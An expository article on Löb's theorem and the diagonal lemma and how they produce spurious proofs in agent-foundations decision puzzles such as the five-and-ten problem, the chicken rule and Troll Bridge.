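# Diagonalization and Löb's theorem in the puzzles of agent foundations

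## Self-referring sentences and Löb's theorem

Agent foundations is the theoretical study of agents that reason about themselves, the successors they build and other agents. Its best-known puzzles concern choice, self-trust, cooperation and belief. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic that Martin Löb published in 1955, keeps appearing in them. This could explain why the puzzles seem so entangled, or it could explain little if what they really share is a philosophical difficulty that the mathematics doesn't address.

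As early as August 2008, the blog post *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* raised, in a parenthesis, the worry that a self-modifying AI might be unable to trust a proof system just like its own. By 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, were citing the theorem so often that Patrick LaVictoire wrote an introduction to explain why. The short answer, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) quotes, is that the theorem is a basic example of the self-reference that arises when an algorithm has to treat its own output as one of the facts it reasons about.

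### Arithmetic about proofs

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard axiom system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, .... Its axioms give the rules for adding one, addition and multiplication, plus induction, which is the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Induction is an infinite list of axioms, one for each property that a formula of arithmetic can express, but a computer can check whether a given formula is on the list. A proof in PA is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. "PA proves φ", written PA ⊢ φ, means only that some proof in PA ends with φ. PA is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. Nearly all mathematicians believe it is both.

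PA's vocabulary covers only numbers, so a statement about proofs has to be expressed as a statement about numbers. In 1931, Kurt Gödel made this possible with a code that turns every formula into a number. The code assigns a number to each symbol, then uses a little number theory to pack a string of symbols into a single number. Repeating the process packs a whole proof, which is a string of formulas, into a single number. The idea looks less strange now than it did then, because a text file on a computer is already one long binary number. The number for a formula φ is called its Gödel number, written ⌜φ⌝.

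The code turns facts about text into facts about numbers. One arithmetical function takes the number of any formula to the number of its negation. A formula Prf(x, y) holds exactly when x is the number of a PA proof of the formula with number y. We use Prf to define the provability predicate, where □φ abbreviates "there is a number x such that Prf(x, ⌜φ⌝)", meaning that φ has a proof in PA.

PA proves □φ whenever φ has a proof, but it may not prove ¬□φ when φ has none. Any proof of φ has a code number, and a finite calculation inside PA confirms that this number codes a proof of φ. If φ has no proof, PA can confirm for each number separately that it does not code one. These are infinitely many theorems, however, and PA may have no single proof of the general statement ¬□φ, which covers every number at once.

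### Self-reference by substitution

How can a sentence of arithmetic refer to itself? It cannot simply contain its own code number, because in the usual codes a sentence's number is larger than any number written out inside it. But a sentence can contain a recipe that yields its own code number. That is the content of the diagonal lemma: for any property F that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence ψ such that

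PA ⊢ ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives the full proof, whose one trick is to replace the free variable x in a formula with the formula's own code number. The resulting sentence is the formula's self-application. Computing the code number of a self-application is mechanical, so arithmetic can express the computation. Let B(x) be the formula "the self-application of formula number x has property F", and let k be B's code number. Let ψ be B(k), the self-application of B.

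B(k) attributes F to the code number of the self-application of formula number k. Formula number k is B, so its self-application is B(k), which is ψ. Hence ψ holds exactly when its own code number has property F. PA proves this equivalence because identifying the self-application of formula number k is a finite calculation.

Gödel used this construction only for provability, and Rudolf Carnap apparently found the general lemma in 1934. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* cautions that a "self-referring sentence" ψ need not mean the same thing as F(⌜ψ⌝). The lemma guarantees only that the two have the same truth value and that PA proves this. That equivalence is enough for the puzzles about agents.

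Programs can do the same, and programmers call it quining, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. A quine is a program that prints its own source code. The lecture notes University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem* give an example in Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

Here s is a template with a slot marked %r, and the expression s % s fills the slot with the template's own text. The template corresponds to B, and filling it with itself corresponds to B(k).

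The recursion theorem, which the notes go on to prove, shows that a program can use its own code in any computation, not only print it. Let M be any program that takes two inputs, the code of some program and a further input x. Then there is a program Q that, on input x, does whatever M would do with Q's own code and x. Q runs three pieces in order. The first writes down a fixed text, which is the code of the other two pieces. The second reads that text, works out the code of a program that would write it, and joins that code to the text to get the whole code of Q. The third is M, which runs on Q's code and x. A programmer may therefore write "let this program obtain its own source code" as an ordinary instruction, and every agent in the puzzles that reasons about its own decision procedure relies on this.

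### What provability obeys

Three facts about □, the derivability conditions, do almost all the work in what follows.

- D1: if PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ. Whatever has a proof, PA proves that it has one.
- D2: PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ, one more step gives a proof of ψ, and PA proves that this is so.
- D3: PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ. The reasoning behind D1 goes through inside PA: if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable.

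These three conditions come from Löb's paper. Löb listed five, but the philosopher Volker Halbach and the logician Albert Visser point out that these three suffice. Their *The Henkin Sentence* (2014) retells the whole history.

Some formulas pick out exactly the provable sentences and still violate the conditions. J. Barkley Rosser devised one in 1936. A sentence φ is "Rosser-provable" if it has a proof and no proof with a smaller code number proves its negation. If PA is consistent, the second clause excludes nothing, so the Rosser-provable sentences are exactly the provable ones. Yet PA proves that no contradiction is Rosser-provable, while it does not prove that no contradiction is provable in the ordinary sense. The theorems below therefore depend on how a formula defines provability, not only on which sentences it picks out.

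### "Not true", "not provable" and "provable"

Suppose arithmetic had a formula True(x) such that PA proved True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. Applying the diagonal lemma to ¬True(x) gives a sentence λ with PA ⊢ λ ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝), a formal version of the liar paradox. Since PA would also prove True(⌜λ⌝) ↔ λ, it would prove λ ↔ ¬λ and be inconsistent. Arithmetic therefore has no such formula, which is Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth. As a result, no single sentence of PA can express that everything PA proves is true. The nearest substitute is the soundness schema, an infinite collection that contains the sentence □φ → φ for each sentence φ.

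Applying the lemma to "not provable" gives Gödel's sentence G, with PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, it would prove □G by D1 and ¬G by the equivalence, so it would be inconsistent. If PA proved ¬G, it would prove □G, which states that a proof of G exists. No such proof exists, so PA would be unsound. PA therefore proves neither G nor ¬G, which is the first incompleteness theorem. G is true because it is equivalent to the statement that G has no proof, and it has none.

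In 1952 the American logician Leon Henkin asked about the remaining case, a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that PA ⊢ H ↔ □H. He wanted to know whether H is provable. The equivalence doesn't seem to settle this, because both answers seem to fit it. If H has a proof, then H is true, and if H has no proof, then H is false.

Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula one uses to express provability. One of his examples, in a simpler form that Henkin suggested, is the formula "x is provable, and x is not q", where a diagonal construction makes q the code of the sentence that results from putting q in for x. That sentence contains the clause "q is not q", so PA refutes it. Since PA does not prove the sentence, excluding it changes nothing, and the formula is still true of exactly the codes of provable sentences. In a review of Kreisel's paper,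 Henkin objected that a formula of this kind expresses a different proposition from "x is provable", even if the two are true of the same numbers.

Löb (1955) showed in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* that H is provable whenever the provability formula meets the derivability conditions. Kreisel's doctored formula fails D2. An earlier version of the paper dealt only with Henkin's sentence. An anonymous referee suggested the more general statement now called Löb's theorem, and Henkin later told Visser that he had been the referee.

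### The proof

Löb's theorem: if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

The proof of Löb's theorem is modeled on a fallacy. Let S be the sentence "If S is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose S is true. Then if S is true, Santa Claus exists. Since S is true by supposition, Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is S itself. So S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. Löb published a version with an arbitrary sentence A in place of "Santa Claus exists" and observed that, unlike the liar paradox, it does not use the word "not". The Open Logic Project, a free logic textbook, presents the Santa Claus argument as the idea behind the formal proof.

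We get that proof by replacing "true" with "provable" and applying the diagonal lemma to the property "if x is provable, then φ". The lemma gives a sentence L with PA ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ). If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then every line in the second column below is a theorem of PA.

| Line | Theorem of PA | Reason | Santa Claus counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | diagonal lemma | S is "If S is true, then Santa Claus exists" |
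| 2 | □L → □(□L → φ) | line 1 with D1 and D2 | If S is true, then what S states is true |
| 3 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | line 2 with D2 | If S is true and its "if" part is true, so is its "then" part |
| 4 | □L → □□L | D3 | If S is true, its "if" part is true |
| 5 | □L → □φ | lines 3 and 4 | If S is true, then "Santa Claus exists" is true |
| 6 | □L → φ | line 5 with the assumption □φ → φ | If S is true, then Santa Claus exists |
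| 7 | L | lines 1 and 6 | That is S itself |
| 8 | □L | line 7 with D1 | So S is true |
| 9 | φ | lines 6 and 8 | So Santa Claus exists |

The fallacy and the proof part company at line 6. In English the step from "'Santa Claus exists' is true" to "Santa Claus exists" is free, and so the argument proves anything whatever. PA has no truth predicate with which to state the paradox, by Tarski's theorem, and for provability the corresponding step, from □φ to φ, is not free. It is available only where PA already proves □φ → φ. What was a paradox about truth thus becomes a theorem about which instances of the soundness schema PA can prove. They are exactly those in which φ is itself a theorem. (If φ is a theorem, then "if anything at all, then φ" is a theorem too, so the converse is trivial.)

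Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question in one line. Since PA ⊢ H ↔ □H, we have PA ⊢ □H → H, and so PA ⊢ H by the theorem. The entire argument in the table can also be formalized in PA, which gives an internal version of the theorem: PA ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

### Consistency and the tower above PA

The symbol ⊥ stands for a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1. PA is consistent exactly if it does not prove ⊥, so ¬□⊥ expresses PA's consistency. "Not A" is equivalent to "if A, then ⊥", so ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, the instance of the soundness schema for φ = ⊥. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that instance only if it proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

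Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA ⊢ □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to PA as an axiom. The enlarged system proves ¬□φ, the statement that PA does not prove φ. PA fails to prove φ exactly when the enlarged system is consistent, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. Gödel's theorem also applies to this system and implies that it is inconsistent. Since adding ¬φ to PA produces a contradiction, PA proves φ.

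Adding the missing sentence as an axiom does not solve the problem, because the second incompleteness theorem applies to the new system too. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. If PA is sound, all of these systems are sound, and each proves the consistency of those before it but not its own. Adding the whole soundness schema for PA does not help either, because the resulting system has a new provability predicate and a new soundness schema, and Löb's theorem applies to that system as well.

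### Why the result surprises

Löb's theorem is unsettling because □φ → φ appears to claim so little. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers that was still open at the time. Someone with no idea whether the hypothesis was true could still feel safe in granting that if it had a proof, it was true. Yet proving even that much in PA would have meant proving the hypothesis. When φ is false and PA is sound, φ has no proof, so "if φ is provable, then φ" is true because its "if" part is false. PA proves none of these true conditionals about false sentences, and Arbital's online explainer *Löb's theorem* remarks that they are just the sentences that would most increase one's confidence in the system.

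Stranger still, PA proves every particular case. For any number n, consider the sentence "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". If n does code a proof of φ, then φ is a theorem of PA, and the conditional follows. If n does not, PA can prove that by calculation, and the conditional follows again. So PA ⊢ Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝) → φ for each n separately. But PA can still fail to prove the general statement that if some number codes a proof of φ, then φ.

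In PA, the particular cases do not together imply the general one, because PA has nonstandard models. The standard model consists only of the ordinary natural numbers, 0, 1, 2 and so on. A nonstandard model also satisfies all of PA's axioms, but it has extra elements that come after all the ordinary numbers and that counting from 0 never reaches.

Since PA does not prove ¬□⊥, there is a model of PA in which □⊥ holds. No ordinary number codes a proof of 0 = 1, so one of the model's extra elements must satisfy the formula "x codes a proof of 0 = 1". The "proof" it codes would be infinitely long, so nobody could write it down. But PA's axioms do not rule this element out, so PA can prove a statement about all proofs only if the statement also holds for such infinite "proofs". For the same reason, consistency is a much weaker guarantee than soundness. Adding the false axiom □⊥ to PA gives a consistent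 system that proves PA is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem is a tool as well as a prohibition, because a programmer can make its premise true by design. Quining lets us write a program that searches all PA proofs in order for a proof that the program itself prints 1, and prints 1 as soon as it finds one. Let H be the sentence "the program prints 1". The program prints 1 exactly if such a proof exists, and PA can prove this from the source code, so PA ⊢ H ↔ □H. This makes H a version of Henkin's sentence. The right-to-left direction, PA ⊢ □H → H, is the premise of Löb's theorem, so PA proves H. A proof therefore exists, and the program eventually finds it and prints 1, even though the code alone might suggest that the search would run forever. This search has no time limit, but Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. In the puzzles about agents, the program outputs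 an action and searches for a proof about the consequences of taking it.

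## The five-and-ten problem: how an agent proves that the better option is worse

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It knows its own source code and the exact rules of its world. It should take the $10, but a simple program that chooses by proving theorems about its own choice can end up taking the $5, even though every step of its reasoning is valid.

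The setting below, with a small change to the agent's rule, comes from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts on. The world is a program U that outputs a payoff in dollars, and the agent is a program A that outputs 5 or 10. Quining lets each program refer to the other's code.

```
U:  if A() = 10, return 10
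    if A() = 5,  return 5

A:  go through all PA proofs in a fixed order
    stop at the first proof of a sentence of the form
      "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
    if x > y, return 5; otherwise return 10
```

The word "if" in these sentences has its logical meaning, which doesn't involve causation. "If P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. When P is false, the sentence is true whatever Q is, and logicians call it vacuously true. Since the agent takes only one of the two bills, one half of every payoff sentence must be vacuously true.

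### The proof

Let S be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". Its second half looks wrong, because U pays $10 to an agent that takes the $10. Assume for now that if S has a proof, the search finds that proof before one of any other payoff sentence.

1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. The search stops at it, and since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. U pays $5, so the first half of S is true.
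4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of S is vacuously true.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true.

We can formalize this argument about the two programs in PA, so PA ⊢ □S → S. Löb's theorem then gives PA ⊢ S. The search therefore stops at a proof of S, and the agent takes the $5.

S is true because the agent takes the $5, so PA has proved nothing false here. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, the agent takes the $5 because it can prove that the $10 is worth little, and it can prove that because it takes the $5. They call "if I take the $10, I get $0" a spurious counterfactual, meaning a provable statement about what an action would lead to that holds only because the agent does not take that action. More thought does not correct the mistake, since the agent's conclusion is a theorem. Experience does not correct it either, since the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees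 what doing so pays.

### Which proof comes first

Step 2 depends on the assumption about the order of the search. Let T be the true sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 10". T has a short proof that uses only the code of U. Suppose the search reaches this proof first. The agent then takes the $10 and receives it, which makes S false. The search up to that point is finite, so PA proves that this happens and therefore proves ¬S. If PA also proved □S → S, Löb's theorem would give S, and PA would be inconsistent. So the Löbian argument fails at step 2, because a proof of S later in the list would not affect an agent that has already stopped.

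PA now proves that this agent takes the $10, so "if I take the $5, I get $0" is a vacuous but harmless theorem. People may be in a similar position. In a discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), an online treatment of the same problem, Demski says that someone who is sure of taking the $10 might have absurd ideas about the alternative, for example that they would have to be blind to take the $5. That person still does fine, but a formal agent can have equally absurd ideas about the $10 while it takes the $5.

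One objection is that the failure is just the result of a badly written program. *Embedded Agency* concedes that its agent is a slight cheat, because its code returns 5 if it finds a proof that favors the $5 and otherwise returns 10. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that the agent's design faces a dilemma. If the agent acts on whichever payoff proof it finds first, it cannot show that a proof of S would come before a conflicting proof, so it cannot establish □S → S. If its code looks specifically for S, it can establish □S → S, but then its programmer has told it to obey a bad proof.

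*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) contains a result that covers many agents between these two extremes. These agents have a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports correctly whether PA proves a given sentence, so they never wait for a search to end. For each bill, one such agent tries the payoffs 0, 5 and 10 in that order and records the first for which PA proves "if I take this bill, I get this payoff". It then takes the bill with the higher recorded payoff, or the $5 if there is a tie.

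This program doesn't mention S, but its choice depends on its rule for ties, even though the true payoffs do not tie. Suppose ties go to the $5 and PA proves that the agent does not take the $10. Then PA also proves, vacuously, "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0". The agent tries that payoff first, so it records 0 for the $10. Whatever it records for the $5 is at least 0, so it takes the $5. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves that the agent does not take the $10, then the agent does not take it". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent does not take the $10. If ties go to the $10 instead, the same argument with the bills exchanged shows that the agent takes the $10.

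An ordinary-looking program can fail without any instruction to look for S, though the objection is right that the failure is not inevitable. Benson-Tilsen stresses that getting from "a proof exists" to "the agent will find it" requires knowing a lot about the search order, and that not every agent can have this knowledge about both bills. Otherwise the same argument would also prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

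Searching for short proofs first works in the basic game, because the proof of T is short, but it can fail in other games. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), by the programmer Vladimir Slepnev, shows how. (UDT is updateless decision theory, the line of work from which these agents come.) In the example, the part of U that runs when the agent makes the better choice does a long calculation just before it returns the payoff. A proof that isn't spurious now has to work through that calculation. A spurious proof stays about as short as before, because it relies on the agent never reaching that code. If the long calculation ends in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the agent may make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

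In Slepnev's main example, a separate program gives the agent a proof that some action is best, and the agent checks the proof and takes that action if the proof is valid. The program searches only for a proof that the worse action is best. By Löb's theorem, it finds one, and the agent confirms that every line is correct and takes the worse action. A source of mathematical arguments can therefore steer the agent by selecting among valid arguments, even if it never gives an invalid one.

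### Does a limit on the search help?

Every real program must eventually stop searching, whereas □S allows a proof of any length. With a limit on the search, step 2 no longer follows, because the only proofs of S might be too long for the agent to find. But the problem remains when the limit is large enough, by Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. In *Embedded Agency*, too, the agent takes the $5 if it searches for long enough. With a shorter search it takes the $10, but only because that is its default when it finds no proof. That default would be wrong in a game where the other action was better.

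Uncertainty does not reliably help either. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that is only 95% sure it faces this problem, and point out that the usual failure can occur within the 95%. An agent might also allow for a small chance that its hardware will fail. They describe one that nearly always goes left and could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, since it would then be insane. The agent now has a well-defined expectation about going right, but that expectation reflects its broken circuits and not whether the path on the right is any good.

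### Why choose by proof at all?

A fixed program in a fixed world takes exactly one action, so it is not clear what it means for the program to pick the best of several. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), Slepnev proposed an agent that searches all proofs up to a certain length for theorems of the form "if the agent outputs a, the world outputs u", then outputs the action with the largest u. In this proposal, the actions the agent "could" take are the ones that appear in such theorems.

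The proposal built on updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai had put forward on LessWrong in 2009. In that theory, an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its algorithm everywhere the algorithm runs. Slepnev's example was Newcomb's problem. A player may take a closed box alone or with a second box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. In Slepnev's program, the prediction is another call to the agent's code. The agent can then easily prove from the world's code that taking one box brings $1,000,000 and taking both brings $1,000, so it takes one.

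The main advantage of proof search is that nobody has to tell the agent where its copies are in the world. This holds even if the predictor runs a differently written program, as long as that program provably gives the same output as the agent's.

This first agent also had some protection against spurious proofs. If it could prove that it would not take action a, it could also prove that a brings any given payoff, including the largest. It would then take a, contradicting the first proof. The agents that fail in the five-and-ten problem stop at the first proof they find, or record only one payoff for each action. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein, later a researcher at MIRI, with first pointing out that spurious proofs could be a problem for UDT.

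Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015), trace the difficulty to what philosophers call counterpossibles, conditionals whose "if" part is logically impossible. If a deterministic program outputs 5, then "the program outputs 10" is as impossible as 1 + 1 = 3. Yet some counterpossibles seem better than others. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. A description of how internet encryption would break down if P equaled NP would still seem right after someone had proved P ≠ NP. But in ordinary logic everything follows from a falsehood, so no such description is better than any other.

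Other decision theories have related problems. A common way to evaluate an action is to condition on it, which requires dividing by the probability of taking it. If the agent is certain not to take the action, that probability is zero and the division is undefined. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents* examines functional decision theory, under which agents consider what would happen if their decision algorithm gave a different output. For a deterministic algorithm, this is also a counterpossible.

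Demski and Garrabrant are concerned that nobody can say what it means to work out the consequences of an action, even when the agent knows everything relevant and only has to choose the larger sum. They do not expect intelligent machines to leave $10 bills on tables.

### Playing chicken with the universe

The best-known repair, the chicken rule, adds an instruction at the start of the agent's program to immediately take any action that PA proves the agent does not take. Vladimir Nesov, who worked on these agents with Slepnev, formulated it in 2011 as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) describes the resulting agent in three steps.

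1. If PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a payoff u for which PA proves "if A() = a, then U() = u".
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found.

In the case of the two bills, PA proves "if A() = 10, then U() = 10" from U's code alone. Suppose PA also proved the spurious "if A() = 10, then U() = 0". PA could then combine the two sentences to prove A() ≠ 10. In step 1 the agent would take an action that PA had proved it would not take, so PA would have proved a falsehood. This is impossible if PA is sound, so the agent finds only the correct payoffs and takes the $10.

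Slepnev's post originally gave the conclusion of this argument as "inconsistent", and a reader corrected it to "unsound". The difference matters because the chicken rule itself can produce the wrong choice when the agent's system is consistent but unsound. One such system is PA plus the false axiom □⊥. This system proves that every sentence has a proof in the system. If the agent uses it and checks the $10 before the $5 in step 1, the system proves that it proves A() ≠ 10, so it proves that the agent takes the $10 under the chicken rule, and hence that A() ≠ 5. But the system does not actually prove A() ≠ 10, so the agent moves on to the $5, finds the proof of A() ≠ 5, and takes the $5.

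For the same reason, the agent cannot prove in PA that its method is safe. The safety argument assumes that PA is sound, and PA cannot prove its own soundness.

The rule has other problems. No computer program can be a halting oracle, and without one the programmer has to limit the length of proofs. Slepnev called this limit a "magic constant" because nothing in the description of the world determines it. Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent is sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and that an agent able to edit its code might delete the rule. The rule is also hard to carry over to agents that use probabilities, since requiring the agent to take any action that has probability zero may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal amount. According to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, the analogous fix for agents that learn is to try every action at random now and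 then.

Some critics doubt that the chicken rule blocks spurious proofs even in its own setting. In *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*, the agent always pictures the number it is about to choose. Suppose a brain scan yields a proof that it will picture 5, and the proof doesn't mention what it will choose. If it chose 10, it would picture 10, which contradicts the proof, and any payoff can be derived from a contradiction. According to the post, the chicken rule never applies because the agent has proved nothing about its action.

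This objection is mistaken for an agent with an oracle. The two facts about picturing imply that the agent does not choose 10, so PA proves this and the oracle reports it. The objection does apply to a program that finds only some of the consequences of what it has proved. Garrabrant notes in the discussion of *Decision Theory* that such a program might miss "I take 5" but prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2", and complete the Löbian argument with that.

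A deeper problem is that the agent evaluates the bill it doesn't take by what happens in nonstandard models of PA. PA proves "if I take this bill, I get u" exactly when the agent gets u in every model of PA in which it takes the bill. In the standard model, it takes only one bill. It takes the other only in nonstandard models, where an infinitely long "proof" that it does not take that bill triggers the chicken rule and makes it take the bill.

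One can design a game that exploits this. Let the $10 bill be worthless if PA proves that the agent does not take it, and worth $10 otherwise. A program that simply takes the $10 bill gets $10. The chicken-rule agent takes the $5, because the $10 bill is worthless in every model of PA in which this agent takes it.

### Choosing the order of the search

If the trouble comes from the order in which the agent looks for proofs, a programmer could try to choose a safe order. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that starts with the best outcome and checks whether PA proves that any action leads to it. If not, the agent moves on to the next-best outcome. If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then have to take that action, contrary to the proof, or take another action that provably leads to the best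 outcome. So if PA is sound, the agent does as well as it provably can.

Benson-Tilsen proved that if the programmer knows only which actions and payoffs are possible, an agent that records one payoff per action is certain to choose well only if its search for every action starts with the highest possible payoff. This amounts to playing chicken. When PA proves that the agent won't take an action, the agent records the top payoff for that action, which pushes the agent toward taking it.

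The protection depends on the agent reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein apply the same procedure to a program that always outputs Low, in a game where High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that this program does not output Med, so it also proves that if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it reports that Med is the program's best option. The program outputs Low whatever the procedure reports, so nothing rules out the spurious proof.

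Another idea is to leave the order alone and screen out spurious conditionals by proof length. A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post suggested counting "if P, then Q" as silly when the easiest way to prove it is to refute P or prove Q outright. Slepnev replied that he could lead any such test into a Löbian trap by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* later presented a problem case in which the agent's payoff depends on whether a proof system is consistent.

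### Treating the action as an intervention

The simplest repair is to replace A() in the world's code with the constant 10 and compute what U returns, rather than asking what follows from "A() = 10". U returns 10, and with the constant 5 it returns 5. The agent's own behavior never enters the calculation, so there is nothing to apply Löb's theorem to. Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, treats actions the same way. It cuts the action off from its causes, sets it to a chosen value and traces the effects.

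The agent now has to know which part of the world is its action. Soares and Fallenstein note that this is unclear if, for example, the agent runs on several machines at once. Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that changes only its own action treats the other program's probability of cooperating as a fixed number p. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the agent defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated. The absent-minded driver problem, in which a driver makes the same decision at two junctions that look the same, also raises the question of how much of the world an intervention should change.

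Soares and Fallenstein also consider intervening on the algorithm instead of on a single physical action, which would change both programs at once. But the agent would have to recognize its algorithm even when it is written in another programming language. It would also have to decide what a change to its algorithm implies for an opponent that copies it 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise.

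Garrabrant combines the two puzzles in the discussion of *Decision Theory*. An agent and its twin run the same code, and each chooses between $5 and $10, but both get nothing if their choices differ. Suppose the agent disregards any proof about its own action but accepts proofs about its twin. It can prove that they will act alike, which favors the $10. By a Löbian argument, it can also prove that its twin takes the $5, which makes taking the $10 worth nothing. If the agent takes the $5 when its proofs conflict, so does its twin, which completes the Löbian argument. The agent accepts this spurious proof because it treats its twin as an ordinary part of its surroundings.

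## The Troll Bridge problem: the same proof against agents that explore

In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll underneath will destroy the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Crossing for a good reason is safe, yet some agents can prove that the bridge will collapse if they cross, so they stay where they are. These include agents that follow the chicken rule, the best-known protection against the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem. Sam Eisenstat discovered these results, and Abram Demski set them out in *Troll Bridge* (2019).

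### An agent that needs a proof

In the logical version, the troll acts if and only if PA is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so an agent that relied on one could "prove" that any action was best. The agent below is slightly simpler than Demski's and uses a halting oracle to determine what PA proves.

```
U:  if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent, return -10
    if A() = cross and PA is consistent,   return 10
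    if A() = stay,                         return 0

A:  if PA proves "if A() = cross then U() = 10", cross
    otherwise, stay
```

This agent has a built-in chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent stays, PA would also prove, vacuously, that crossing yields 10, so the agent would cross.

Let E be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose PA proves E.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
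3. It crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10. Together with E, this gives a PA proof that the agent does not cross.
4. PA can also verify that the agent's condition for crossing holds, so PA proves that the agent does cross.
5. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll destroys the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves E, E is true.

We can formalize this argument in PA, so PA ⊢ □E → E. Löb's theorem then gives PA ⊢ E, so the agent stays if PA is consistent.

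The order of the two suppositions matters. Demski's write-up first supposes that the agent crosses and applies Löb's theorem under that supposition. A reader pointed out that this is not valid in general. The order above, which Demski uses elsewhere in the discussion, avoids the problem.

PA proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent. The agent therefore crosses only in nonstandard models, and the bridge collapses in every model where it crosses. The agent judges crossing by those models, so E is more than a vacuous truth about an action the agent doesn't take.

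Eisenstat's original example had no troll, and its payoffs were 10, 0 and 5. It was a counterexample to a conjecture of Garrabrant's about proof length. According to the conjecture, if PA proves both "if P, then Q" and "if P, then not Q", the one with the much shorter proof gives the real consequence of P. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat limits the agent's search to proofs of length n. The length of the proof that crossing fails then grows only like log n. Any proof that crossing succeeds must be longer than n, since the agent would find a shorter one and cross. The conjecture therefore wrongly implies that failure is the real consequence of crossing. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed another version, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too.

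### Trying actions at random

An agent that learns from experience has its own form of the five-and-ten problem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives an example that uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them over time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) introduced the algorithm in *Logical Induction*. Its probabilities are prices in a simulated betting market. Suppose the richest trader bets that if the agent takes the $10, it will get nothing. The agent trusts the market and takes the $5. The market cancels the bet because the agent didn't take the $10, so the trader loses no money and can make the same bet in the next round.

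The usual fix is random exploration, in which the agent ignores its estimates with a small probability ε and picks an action at random. It then sometimes takes the $10, and the trader loses money. In the long run, the agent takes the $10 all but about a fraction ε of the time.

Demski connects this repair to the chicken rule through a series of small changes:

- Take any action that PA proves you will not take.
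- Take any action to which you give probability zero.
- Take any action to which you give a probability below ε.
- Take each action at random with probability ε.

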